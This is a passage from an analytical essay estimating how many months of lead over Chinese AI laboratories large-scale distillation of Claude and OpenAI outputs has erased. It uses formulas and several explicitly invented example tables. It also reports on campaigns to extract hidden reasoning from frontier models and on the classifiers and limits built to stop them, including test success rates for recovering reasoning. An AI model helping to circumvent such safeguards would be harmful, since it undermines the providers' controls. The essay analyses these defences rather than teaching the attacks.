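In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) compared human and model teachers. They asked volunteers who had competed in mathematics to solve 50 problems and write down their thinking in detail. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, solved the same problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set of solutions and tested both resulting models on 256 competition problems.

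| Training data | Share solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| 50 solutions by the reasoning model | 19.3% |
| 50 human solutions, first version | 5.5% |
| 50 human solutions, fourth version | 4.5% |
| Fourth version after editing by a language model | 7.8% to 10.0% |
| 2,499 to 4,953 solutions by a model without long reasoning | 11.5% to 12.3% |

The volunteers wrote in different styles, which may have made their solutions harder to learn from. People also tend to write up a solution after finding it, so they put the conclusion before the steps that led to it. The volunteers changed the order in their fourth version, but the score didn't improve. By contrast, 50 solutions in which the reasoning model got the wrong final answer raised the student's score to 21.2%. The student apparently needed an example of how to work through a problem, which an open-weight model could provide.

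Fifty examples are too few to rule out human data, and Du and colleagues still hope that better-curated solutions would work. But experts cannot match the volume of a model's output. If each of Olmo 3's 2.25 million examples took one hour to write, 1,000 experts working 40 hours a week would need 56 weeks. A laboratory would do better to have experts write the problems, answers and marking criteria, and have a model write the long solutions.

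China's shortage of data suppliers would add to the delay. CNAS takes the shortage as a sign that Chinese developers may depend on distillation. Interconnected argues that demand would fix it, because new suppliers can easily enter the market. If so, losing frontier outputs would be a temporary setback. Neither source estimates how long a data industry would take to grow.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

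The essay by an author at Zyphra relies mainly on reinforcement learning (RL) as the substitute, because the student learns from its own attempts rather than a rival's outputs. The student needs only occasional successes to start, and rejection sampling can get it to that point. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a pretrained model by RL alone, although this was less efficient and the result had some flaws. The author considers getting RL started easier than building good environments and graders, which a laboratory needs whether or not it distils.

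Olmo 3's results partly test the claim that the large gains come from RL. The table gives the 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each training stage. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate teacher models, and in the second, it learns to prefer Qwen3 32B's answers to those of a much weaker model.

| Test | Imitation | Preference training | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
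| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |

RL doubled the score on following precise instructions and added about seven points in mathematics. It hardly changed the programming or science scores, which were already high after the model learned from teachers, so the Zyphra author's claim holds for only some skills. *Olmo 3* reports that more imitation, through further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's solutions, made the model worse. Longer RL was still improving the model when the team ran out of compute, and a follower with few chips would probably run out too.

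RL is a weaker substitute for frontier outputs on long agentic tasks. In the comparison by Raoof and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100,000 model-written examples raised Qwen3-32B's average on seven agentic benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. Two versions that other groups had trained with RL averaged about 27%. The comparison is uneven because those groups used only 4,500 tasks each, but it suggests that imitation produces quick early gains on agentic work.

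Each attempt at a long task also uses more tokens. CNAS contrasts problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve with problems that take 10 million. At 64 attempts per problem, the totals are 640,000 and 640 million tokens. Long tasks are harder to grade too. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, but judging whether a model has converted a large codebase to another language without breaking anything may require a very capable grader. A follower that lost access to Claude would also lose it as a grader.

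### User data and the differences between laboratories

Labs inside large technology companies can train on data from those companies' other products. The newsletter Interconnected rates ByteDance's video data and Xiaomi's device usage data as at least equal to Google's and Apple's. Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have no such source, so Interconnected predicts that being cut off from frontier outputs would hurt them most.

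User data covers some skills much better than others. Videos can help a model understand images and speech, and search queries show what people want to know. Neither contains many complete records of someone solving a long programming task, which Anthropic says is mainly what Moonshot and MiniMax sought from Claude. This may be why the largest campaign Anthropic has reported came from Alibaba, even though Alibaba has so much data. A large company's money and chips may help it more than its user data, because they let it run open-weight models as teachers, pay experts and do more RL.

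A national estimate has to account for these differences. In the following invented case, two Chinese laboratories reach the same capability level at different times, counted in months from the date the first laboratory actually reached it.

| Laboratory | With frontier outputs | With substitutes only | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4 | 4 months |
| Part of a large company | 2 | 3 | 1 month |
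| China's best | 0 | 3 | 3 months |

The independent laboratory loses four months, but China as a whole loses only three because the other laboratory overtakes the independent one. An analyst who studied only the independent laboratory would overstate how much distillation had reduced the American lead over China.

### The dispute over what frontier outputs add

CNAS argues that frontier outputs let Chinese developers make larger and faster gains than they could on their own. Each round of fine-tuning lets a model solve harder problems during RL, and the stronger model can then produce better data for the next round. A stronger teacher would therefore make every cycle more productive.

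Part of the evidence is the volume of data. CNAS says that the tokens Anthropic reported, even divided among the three laboratories it named, exceed R1's whole fine-tuning dataset by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI put that dataset at 6.4 billion tokens. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Interconnects assumes, the comparison varies more from one laboratory to another.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens (billions) | Multiple of R1's dataset |
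|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 | 20 to 51 |

DeepSeek's share is smaller than the dataset it had already used for R1, and Interconnects expected it to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. MiniMax's share is large enough to matter, but an open-weight teacher model could have generated as many tokens, so the volume alone is weak evidence of what Claude added.

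The behaviour of Chinese laboratories is better evidence. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half of its queries to it within 24 hours. That suggests MiniMax did not consider the older Claude an equally good teacher, though switching was easy. CNAS adds that so much investment by competitive firms would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. This shows that distillation was better value than the alternatives, but its advantage could have been mostly lower cost, which would not necessarily have saved the laboratories any time.

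CNAS also cites Epoch AI's finding that distillation improved models on particular benchmarks, and a statement by Fudan University researcher Wang Xiang that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Neither compares a frontier teacher with a substitute.

Lambert comes closest to making that comparison in Interconnects. He calls synthetic data arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day, but he does not consider distillation from Claude crucial to Chinese post-training. Many models can do most of the routine work of refining data, even if one is usually best, and many are now good enough to teach mathematics. A particular teacher matters most when it is clearly ahead in a skill for which the follower has no training process of its own, as he thought Claude was in agentic work.

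Lambert draws on his experience of building Olmo 3 and the Zyphra author on similar work, so both know how a laboratory would switch teachers, but neither has measured the delay at a Chinese laboratory. The same disagreement appears in a Reuters report that The Straits Times carried in November 2026. A US official said that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, and neither side gave figures.

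The experiments on teachers support Lambert's distinction between skills. In mathematics, open-weight models are already good teachers and score close to frontier models. CNAS's case is stronger for long agentic tasks, where Claude was well ahead of the open-weight models and trial and error costs more.

### Discounting the estimate for substitutes

Let s be the share of distillation's benefit, measured in months, that substitutes would have supplied. Then

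lead erased = (1 − s) × no-substitute estimate

where the no-substitute estimate is the delay for a follower that puts nothing in the place of frontier outputs. The table applies this to the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation. The values of s are illustrations, since nobody has measured it.

| s | Lead erased (months) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 |

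The value of s would differ between skills. If s were 0.9 for competition mathematics and 0.4 for long agentic tasks, the 6.5 months would shrink to 0.65 months for mathematics and 3.9 months for agentic tasks.

To measure s, a laboratory would have to train the same base model in three ways: with frontier outputs, with the best substitutes, and with neither. Suppose the version with substitutes needs d_S extra months to reach the level of the first version, and the version with neither needs d_N. Then

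s = 1 − d_S / d_N

CNAS describes an experiment with only two runs, one with distilled data and one without. If nothing replaced the distilled data in the second run, the experiment would measure d_N but not s. CNAS also notes that outsiders have neither the Chinese base models nor the distilled data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments could measure s for individual skills, but they would need a current frontier teacher and a student large enough to benefit from it.

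Benchmark points are a poor measure of months saved. Suppose the follower's model scores 70 with frontier outputs, 66 with substitutes and 50 with neither. The substitutes provide 16 of the 20 points gained, or 80%. But if the laboratory would need three months to get from 50 to 66 without a teacher, and another three to get from 66 to 70, the substitutes save only half the time. Sequoia Capital argues that distillation mainly shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong base model and a near-frontier system. If so, a follower could still face a long delay even with a substitute that comes close to a frontier teacher on benchmarks.

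To the extent that the 6.5-month figure reflects DeepSeek's comparison of a distilled model with one trained by RL, it already assumes the follower would have used RL, so s should cover only the other substitutes. An analyst who has already subtracted the effect of purchased data from the 6.5 months as a separate channel should leave that out of s too.

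## Who loses access, from what date, and over what period

A follower's substitutes for frontier outputs depend on which other laboratories have also lost access to them, and when. If only one laboratory stops querying Claude, it can still learn from Chinese rivals that continue to do so. If no Chinese laboratory had ever queried an American model, those rivals' models would be different too. The debate involves at least four kinds of restriction, each relevant to a different question.

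| Removal | Question it answers | What stays available |
|---|---|---|
| Single-laboratory removal: one laboratory loses access while its rivals keep it | How much does this laboratory gain by distilling? | Rivals' open-weight models, including those trained on frontier outputs, and all other substitutes |
| National cut-off: every laboratory in a country loses access from today | What would a complete ban achieve from now on? | Outputs collected earlier, models already trained on them, and all other substitutes |
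| No-access history: no laboratory in the country ever had access | How much lead has distillation erased so far? | Human data, reinforcement learning, published methods, and open-weight models as they would have been without frontier outputs |
| Partial cut-off: a policy stops most access but not all | What would a realistic policy achieve? | Everything that survives a national cut-off, plus the remaining queries |

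Only the no-access history, in which Chinese laboratories never had access, measures how much of the lead distillation has erased so far. A national or partial cut-off gives a forecast. Removing a single laboratory's access is a poor measure of a country's lag, because if the best Chinese model comes from a laboratory that still has access, China's lag stays the same however much the excluded laboratory loses.

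ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the closest real case to a single laboratory losing access. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reported that its founder, Zhang Yiming, had barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. But the Taiwanese news site UDN, in *AI競爭白熱化！張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」*, reported that the company also strictly forbids distilling open-weight models, a substitute that the table leaves open, and monitors API use to enforce the rule. Some employees see the policy as one reason ByteDance trails other Chinese laboratories.

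Their view is hard to check, because ByteDance differs from its rivals in other ways. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at the company, explained its position in a December 2026 talk, printed in ITHome's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026). Zhu admitted that ByteDance is fairly far behind the leading American laboratories and attributed this to their head start, resources and data. He cited industry estimates that they may pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. ByteDance would lack those tokens whether or not it used distillation.

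### Indirect inheritance through open-weight models

A laboratory can benefit from a frontier model that it has never queried. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains from American models, others can freely distil from that developer's model. The benefit can also return to the United States. Sequoia Capital describes Chinese open-weight models benefiting from Western frontier models through alleged unauthorised extraction, and Western laboratories then lawfully training on those Chinese models. Its example is Inkling, for which Kimi K2.5 was the teacher.

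If the counterfactual removes only one laboratory's access, an open-weight teacher is a fair substitute, because it would exist whatever that laboratory did. This reasoning fails if the counterfactual removes every laboratory's access, because the open-weight teacher is itself partly a product of the outputs that the analyst is supposed to remove.

In a hypothetical example, an American company releases model A. A Chinese laboratory trains model B partly on A's outputs and publishes B's parameters. A second Chinese laboratory, which has never queried A, trains model C on B's outputs. The second laboratory improves by one ECI point a month.

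| Change to the chain | C's score | Delay to the second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | None |
| The second laboratory may not query A | 144 | None |
| The first laboratory builds B without A's outputs and still publishes it | 142 | 2 months |
| B does not exist | 138 | 6 months |

In a single-laboratory removal, if only the second laboratory loses access, C is as good as before. In a no-access history, the analyst has to replace B with the weaker model that the first laboratory would have built, which delays the second laboratory by two months. Deleting B would triple the estimate, because it would also remove the first laboratory's own work. In a national cut-off, the result depends on whether B was published before the cut-off. If it was, the second laboratory can keep using it, and only B's successors will be worse.

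The chain also bears on a dispute about blame. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that good open-weight teachers weaken the charge that open-weight models are just "distillation washing", since developers no longer need the Claude or GPT APIs. In the example, the second laboratory could truthfully say it had never distilled an American model, even though two of C's points came indirectly from A.

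Real chains are longer and harder to trace. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where training data comes from, warns that training one model on another's outputs adds a second layer of uncertainty about unknown sources. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) presents a method for tracing a distilled model's outputs to the upstream models behind them, and applies it to three open models, two of them from DeepSeek. Such a method could help an analyst find the ancestors that a no-access history has to change, but not estimate how good those ancestors would have been without frontier outputs.

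Frontier outputs also reach followers through the public web. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of how traits pass along chains of models, notes that text collected from the web is increasingly written by models. A Chinese laboratory that had never queried an American API would still have pretrained on some of ChatGPT's answers. The definition of distillation used here covers only outputs obtained by querying, so model-written text from the web stays in the baseline. An analyst who removes it must also remove it for American laboratories, which would change their dates too.

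### A lag that grows and a lag that stays fixed

After a cut-off, the number of months also depends on how long the analyst waits before measuring. Suppose the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year and the follower starts seven months behind, which is the average that Epoch AI found for Chinese models. Seven months at that speed is 8.75 points. While the follower can distil, it keeps pace and stays seven months behind. After the cut-off, it gains only f points a year, so after T years

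gap in points = 8.75 + (15 − f) × T

lag in months = 7 + 12 × (1 − f/15) × T

With f = 12, the gap is 11.75 points after one year, a lag of 9.4 months, and the lag grows to 11.8 months after two years. With f = 9, the lag reaches 11.8 months after one year. These growth rates are invented, although the frontier's rate is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured.

The lead that distillation would have preserved for the follower is the part of the lag above seven months. With f = 12, this lead is 2.4 months after one year and 4.8 months after two. Both figures are correct, so an estimate without a date could refer to either.

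If the leader instead always has the same multiple of the follower's effective compute, the lag is a fixed number of months. On the Institute for Progress's figures, distillation is worth a fourfold increase in compute, or 6.5 months, so losing it would eventually increase the lag from seven months to 13.5. The lag would grow gradually because the follower's existing models wouldn't get worse. Under the simplest assumptions, the follower makes no progress for 6.5 months while its compute grows enough to replace the gain from distillation. It then improves at the frontier's speed again, 13.5 months behind.

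| Time since the cut-off | Lag if f = 12 (months) | Lag if f = 9 (months) | Lag with a constant compute ratio (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 months | 8.2 | 9.4 | 13 |
| 1 year | 9.4 | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| 2 years | 11.8 | 16.6 | 13.5 |

With a constant ratio, the follower's chips and methods together improve as fast as the leader's once the follower has adjusted, whereas with a growing gap they improve more slowly for as long as the cut-off lasts. Measured after one year, the constant ratio is more damaging to the follower than f = 9, but after two years it is less damaging.

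Some evidence supports equal growth in chips. AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that sanctions made compute around 60% more expensive for the Chinese companies. It still found the gap between the countries on track to stay the same size. If methods also spread quickly from leader to follower, as Epoch AI thinks they can even when the follower doesn't query the leader's models, the lag should settle at a new level.

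Other evidence points to slower growth. The Stanford figures discussed earlier, combined with equal gains in efficiency, would have Chinese effective compute growing ninefold a year. If the leader's grew 13-fold, the lag would lengthen by

12 × ln(13/9) / ln(13) ≈ 1.7 months

every year, even after the follower had absorbed the loss of distillation. Tighter chip controls could have a similar effect for a while. IFP puts the American advantage at about ten times China's compute and thinks that stricter controls could raise it to well over 100 times. As the ratio rose, the lag would grow. Once it stopped rising, the lag would settle again, and IFP expects the larger advantage to add only "several months" to the lead.

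The same IFP report, citing an American industry estimate, puts the gain from countering distillation at about seven months, on top of the present lead of about eight. A single figure fits a lag that levels off. If the lag kept growing instead, the seven months would have to be tied to a date. A follower with f = 12 would take almost three years to fall that much further behind, and one with f = 9 about a year and a half.

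The growth model can also be used to work out the growth rates a forecast implies. Anthropic suggested in May 2026 that action on distillation and chips might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. A seven-month lead grows to 12 months in two years if Chinese laboratories gain about 11.9 points a year. It grows to 24 months if they gain only 4.4 points a year, less than a third of the frontier's speed. The upper end therefore assumes either a severe and lasting slowdown in China or a frontier that speeds up a great deal while China does not. Anthropic does expect the frontier to accelerate.

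Interconnected predicts another pattern, in which a permanent end to distillation would be a temporary setback for some laboratories before "life moves on". The lag itself would be temporary only if the follower later improved faster than the frontier. If the follower only returned to the frontier's speed, it would keep the extra lag it had built up.

A steady lag in the past doesn't show which pattern would follow a cut-off. The cycle of distillation that the America First Policy Institute infers would produce a steady lag, but so would a constant compute ratio without any distillation. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when access changes.

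#### When some access remains

A partial cut-off could set the follower back by much less than the share of queries it stops would suggest. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in the data a follower collects puts it two months further ahead. Stopping 90% of the data would then set it back two months, and stopping 99% would set it back four. The follower could reduce the delay further by using its remaining queries on the skills it would find hardest to learn another way.

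The effect of a cut in access also depends on how the remaining queries are distributed. If ten laboratories each keep a tenth of their queries, all of them may have too little data to teach a difficult skill. The total is the same if one laboratory keeps all its queries and the others keep none, but if that laboratory publishes an open-weight model, the other nine can inherit part of the benefit. A percentage reduction in harvested data, such as the figures Anthropic has published for its own defences, therefore can't be converted directly into months of lead.

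### Release dates and the six-month delay

A follower cannot start distilling a model until the leader releases it for others to query, which may be months after the leader finished it. AI Under Heaven observes that Chinese equivalents arrive roughly four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic launches something new.

ChinaTalk uses this link to ask what would happen if American laboratories delayed releases for more safety testing. It supposes that distillation and the other benefits of following closely are worth about six months to China. If American laboratories waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the gap between the two countries' best models might not change much.

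The result depends on how much the extra wait delays the Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk starts from a lag of seven months between releases and nine months between finished models.

| Share of the wait passed on | Chinese delay (months) | Lag between releases (months) | Lag between finished models (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Half | 3 | 4 | 12 |
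| All | 6 | 7 | 15 |

The lag between finished models never shrinks, because American laboratories keep developing at the same speed and only release later. This agrees with ChinaTalk's view that release delays would probably sustain the true gap and might widen it. The lag between releases shrinks unless Chinese releases are delayed by as much as American ones. Someone who looked only at public models could therefore conclude that China was catching up while its laboratories were falling further behind in what they could build.

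Unlike a cut-off, a longer wait delays each American model once. After the change, new teachers arrive as often as before, but six months later, so the lag settles at a new level. The lag also has a limit. If following closely saves Chinese laboratories six months, they can reach the same level alone six months later, and a longer wait can't slow them any more. With an extra wait of 12 months, the lag between finished models would still be at most 15 months, but the lag between releases would fall to one month.

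ChinaTalk attaches caveats to its example. The full six months might not pass on to the follower, because some of the channels ChinaTalk groups under drafting can help the follower before the leader releases its model. Exclusive deals for datasets end whether or not the leader has released a model trained on the data. Researchers can hear about a method while the model is still in testing. An unreleased model on a company's servers can also be stolen, and IFP judges that American AI companies can't currently prevent well-resourced attackers from taking model weights.

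The example also assumes that the delay doesn't affect the frontier. ChinaTalk expects American laboratories to lose some revenue, though it doubts that Chinese ones would necessarily gain it. With less revenue, American laboratories could buy fewer chips and advance the frontier more slowly. But a laboratory can also use an unreleased model in its own research, which would help it without helping its followers.

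Asked whether delaying or gating the release of models such as Mythos would change the contest, Interconnected answers "Not really", because not every Chinese laboratory needs distillation. In the table, this view corresponds to a low share passed on. A change in how long American laboratories wait before release would help settle the disagreement. Most of the wait is passed on to Chinese laboratories if their progress follows American release dates, and little is passed on if it follows the dates on which American laboratories finish their models, or neither.

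### Catching up without overtaking

The calculations so far treat distillation only as a benefit to the follower, but Zhang Yiming has objected that it may also hold the follower back. In July 2026 he told ByteDance's AI division, Seed, that the company would not distil other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, as quoted by AI Under Heaven, he said that the method would "at best, allow us to continually close the gap", and that truly surpassing the leader would be difficult. LatePost was paraphrasing a private meeting, so the wording may not be his. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports* gives a similar account from a different Chinese outlet, in which Zhang asks the team to sacrifice short-term gains for long-term goals.

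The Economist article in the Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison is too strong if taken literally, because Inkling outscored its teacher on several tests. Zhang's objection is more plausible as a claim about what a team learns while distilling.

Zhu says in his talk that a team that adds several trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data in post-training quickly improves its model, but can no longer tell whether its own pretraining was good or bad. As a result, it doesn't develop the coherent methods and experience that original research requires. Zhu also expects distillation to lose value as models do more of their reasoning in internal states that nobody can read as text. If he is right, even a follower that kept its access would eventually fall more than seven months behind.

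A laboratory that loses access after years of distilling has to work alone, without the data pipelines and experience it would already have started building if it had never distilled. The yearly loss of ground could therefore be greater just after a national cut-off than if laboratories had never had access, so analysts shouldn't use one rate to estimate the other.

The objection also implies that the effect could change sign over a long enough period. Suppose a follower forced to work alone gains nine points in the first year and its annual gain then rises by three points each year, while the frontier continues to gain 15 points a year.

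| Years since the cut-off | Follower's gain in that year (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7 |
| 1 | 9 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 15 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 18 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 24 | None: slightly ahead |

If continued distillation would have kept the lag at seven months, losing it sets the follower back by up to 7.2 months in the first four years. That setback is gone by the end of the fifth year, and in the sixth the follower is ahead of where it would have been with distillation. Estimates for the second and sixth years would therefore support opposite conclusions about whether distillation had helped.

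There is no evidence yet that a real laboratory would speed up like this. ByteDance has avoided distilling closed models since 2023, and Zhang acknowledged in 2026 that the policy was causing it to fall behind. Zhu accepted that the company might never lead and could suffer heavily for working alone. Its case fits the early rows of the table, but it would also fit a follower that stays slower permanently. ByteDance can afford to wait because it earns money from other products. An independent laboratory with the same prospects might run out of money before the later gains arrived.

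## What the 2026 restrictions on access show

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made it much harder for rivals to train on their models' hidden reasoning. If the Chinese laboratories that relied on this reasoning then fell further behind while others did not, the difference would be evidence of how much they had gained from it. This is a natural experiment, a change that affects some subjects and not others without a researcher arranging it. It can't yet settle the size of the effect because the two companies tightened access in stages, the laboratories had already stored large amounts of data, and the United States restricted the laboratories' supply of chips at around the same time.

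### What the companies restricted

Customers normally see only a summary of a model's reasoning. Anthropic considers the full transcripts the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic now limits how reasoning can move between accounts, uses classifiers (models that sort requests) to spot attempts to extract it, and bans or caps accounts that keep trying. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar mix of classifiers, API limits, investigations and extra training for its models.

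These measures started on different dates. *Interconnects* noted in February that Google had already stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, probably for fear of distillation. Anthropic included safeguards against distillation in Claude Fable 5, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes. The later dates in the table come from The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* and the companies' announcements.

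| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against distillation |
| 28 July | OpenAI finishes shutting down an extraction campaign that began on 1 July |
| 31 August | Anthropic begins to apply stricter rules to new API accounts |
| 24 September | Anthropic begins to charge for some of the requests it blocks |
| 12 October | Anthropic reports that distillers now harvest 90–99% less data |
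| November | OpenAI reports stronger protection in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

Anthropic's percentage refers to reasoning tokens. Distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them than before, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. KultureGeek points out that Anthropic measured this itself, without an independent audit, and only on its own platform. Distillers may have moved to other providers.

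In OpenAI's automated test of simulated attacks, attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have needed about two attempts per success before and 500 afterwards. In a second test, which targeted reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. On the same assumption, the attempts needed per success rose from about four to 111. How much data real distillers lost also depends on how many attempts they can make before OpenAI blocks them.

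Restricting access to a frontier model's reasoning removes only part of what a follower can learn from it, because much of what the model produces remains visible. In agentic coding, ChinaTalk explains, customers still see actions such as editing files and running tests, because most of these happen on their own machines.

OpenAI tested how much a teacher's hidden reasoning adds to distillation. Starting from the same pretrained student, it trained some copies on what users normally see (answers, summaries of reasoning and interactions with tools) and others on the teacher's exact reasoning. Students trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. They kept their advantage after further reinforcement learning, at least when they could use more computation per answer. This suggests that the quality of the starting point still matters later, even if distilled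 data is mostly a starting point, as the Zyphra essay holds. However, the study covered only cybersecurity, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models' reasoning is worth protecting. The study also measured benchmark scores rather than a delay in months.

### How much the laboratories had collected

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 totaled more than 16 million exchanges from three firms. By September the total had grown more than tenfold, to over 180 million messages from five firms in five months. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives separate counts for four of the firms. The daily averages assume that each firm was active throughout the period.

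| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek collected more than three times as much per day. Neither comparison shows which laboratory gained more, because nobody outside them knows how much of the data they used in training. Moonshot's total also includes about 300,000 requests from its own customers that, according to Anthropic, it forwarded to Claude over ten days, showing the customers Claude's replies. Moonshot may have trained on those replies too, but they would count toward the total even if it hadn't.

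Duplicates and unusable replies can make a large collection less useful than a small one. Suppose two laboratories each collect ten million exchanges. At one, 90% are near-copies of others and half of the rest are unusable, which leaves 500,000 useful examples. At the other, 10% are near-copies and a fifth of the rest are unusable, which leaves 7.2 million. Useful examples also differ in purpose. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, laboratories collected data either for direct training or to create tasks for reinforcement learning, where one exchange may supply a problem that the student model attempts many times.

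Anthropic's counts of exchanges also cannot be combined with its reported 90% fall in reasoning tokens. Exchanges may have fallen by less, since a distiller may continue to collect answers without the reasoning. Infobae reports that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and to research model design. Account bans may have cut off some of that help too, and any delay from losing it would not be an effect of losing distillation.

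### Comparing laboratories before and after

A laboratory's lag can grow for many reasons, so the change has to be compared with the change at laboratories that did not depend on frontier outputs. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

effect = change in lag of reliant laboratories − change in lag of other laboratories

The change at the other laboratories serves as an estimate of how the reliant laboratories would have changed without the restrictions. The numbers in this example are invented.

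| Laboratories | Lag before (months) | Lag after (months) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that relied on frontier outputs | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Two that did not | 8 | 9.5 | +1.5 |

The estimated effect is 1.5 months, half of what an analyst would get from the reliant laboratories alone. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have lost the same amount of ground without the restriction. If new rules on chips set the reliant laboratories back one month more than the others, the restriction set them back only half a month. The estimate could also be too low, because the other laboratories may have been learning from open-weight models trained on frontier outputs. If the restriction set those laboratories back half a month through such models, it set the reliant laboratories back two months.

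Measuring lag in months can create a difference between laboratories that progress equally fast. Suppose every laboratory gains four points on the ECI in six months, but the reliant laboratories have higher scores. If the frontier once took three months to cover the four points the reliant laboratories gained, and six months to cover the four points the others gained, the reliant laboratories' lag grows by three months while the others' lag stays the same. An analyst can avoid this by comparing gains in points and converting the difference to months at a single rate. At 15 points a year, a difference of two points is 1.6 months.

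It is also hard to separate the laboratories that distilled from those that did not. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reported that on 8 September, American agencies including the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematically mining American models since 2024. Anthropic's own list adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. That leaves few well-known laboratories for comparison, and some of those may have distilled without being accused. An alternative is to rank the accused laboratories by how much they relied on frontier outputs and check whether the most reliant lost the most ground, but the published volumes are a poor measure of reliance.

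With so few laboratories, chance could hide a modest effect. Given only the uncertainty in its score, Kimi K3's lag could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1 months. Suppose every lag is this uncertain, the errors are independent, and each of the six laboratories in the example releases one model before the restriction and one after. The estimated effect of the restriction then has a 90% margin of error of about 2.6 months in either direction. An effect of 1.5 months would be hard to distinguish from zero, but one of 6.5 months would be easy to detect.

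### ByteDance as a comparison case

ByteDance seems to fit the group that did not rely on frontier outputs. It is on neither list of accused firms, and it has banned distilling closed models since 2023, so the new safeguards should have affected it little. But its July 2026 ban covered every model from outside the company, according to AI Under Heaven. If ByteDance was still learning from open-weight models until then, it gave them up shortly before its rivals lost much of their access to hidden reasoning.

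Suppose the rivals' lag then grows by three months and ByteDance's by two. Comparing them puts the restriction's effect at one month. But if ByteDance's own ban caused one of its two months, the restriction actually set the rivals back by two months.

ByteDance's experience is also a poor guide to what other laboratories would lose in a forced cut-off, because ByteDance chose to stop distilling. A company is more likely to give up distillation if it expects to lose little or, like ByteDance, can withstand the loss. Its motives may have been partly political. AI Under Heaven cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the company wanted to avoid angering the White House. A company with that aim might also change where it trains its models or how it obtains chips, and those decisions would affect its progress too. ByteDance also distilled OpenAI's products before the 2023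 ban, so it has not always worked without frontier outputs.

A better comparison would use laboratories that lost access at different times for reasons unrelated to their prospects. For example, a provider might detect one laboratory's accounts in July and another's in October. If the laboratories were otherwise similar, the one still collecting data could serve as the comparison for those three months. The July campaign that OpenAI shut down is a possible case, since OpenAI linked a core part of it to people associated with Moonshot. But Moonshot was also using Claude that month, so it still had access to some frontier outputs.

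### The reports of a nine-month lag

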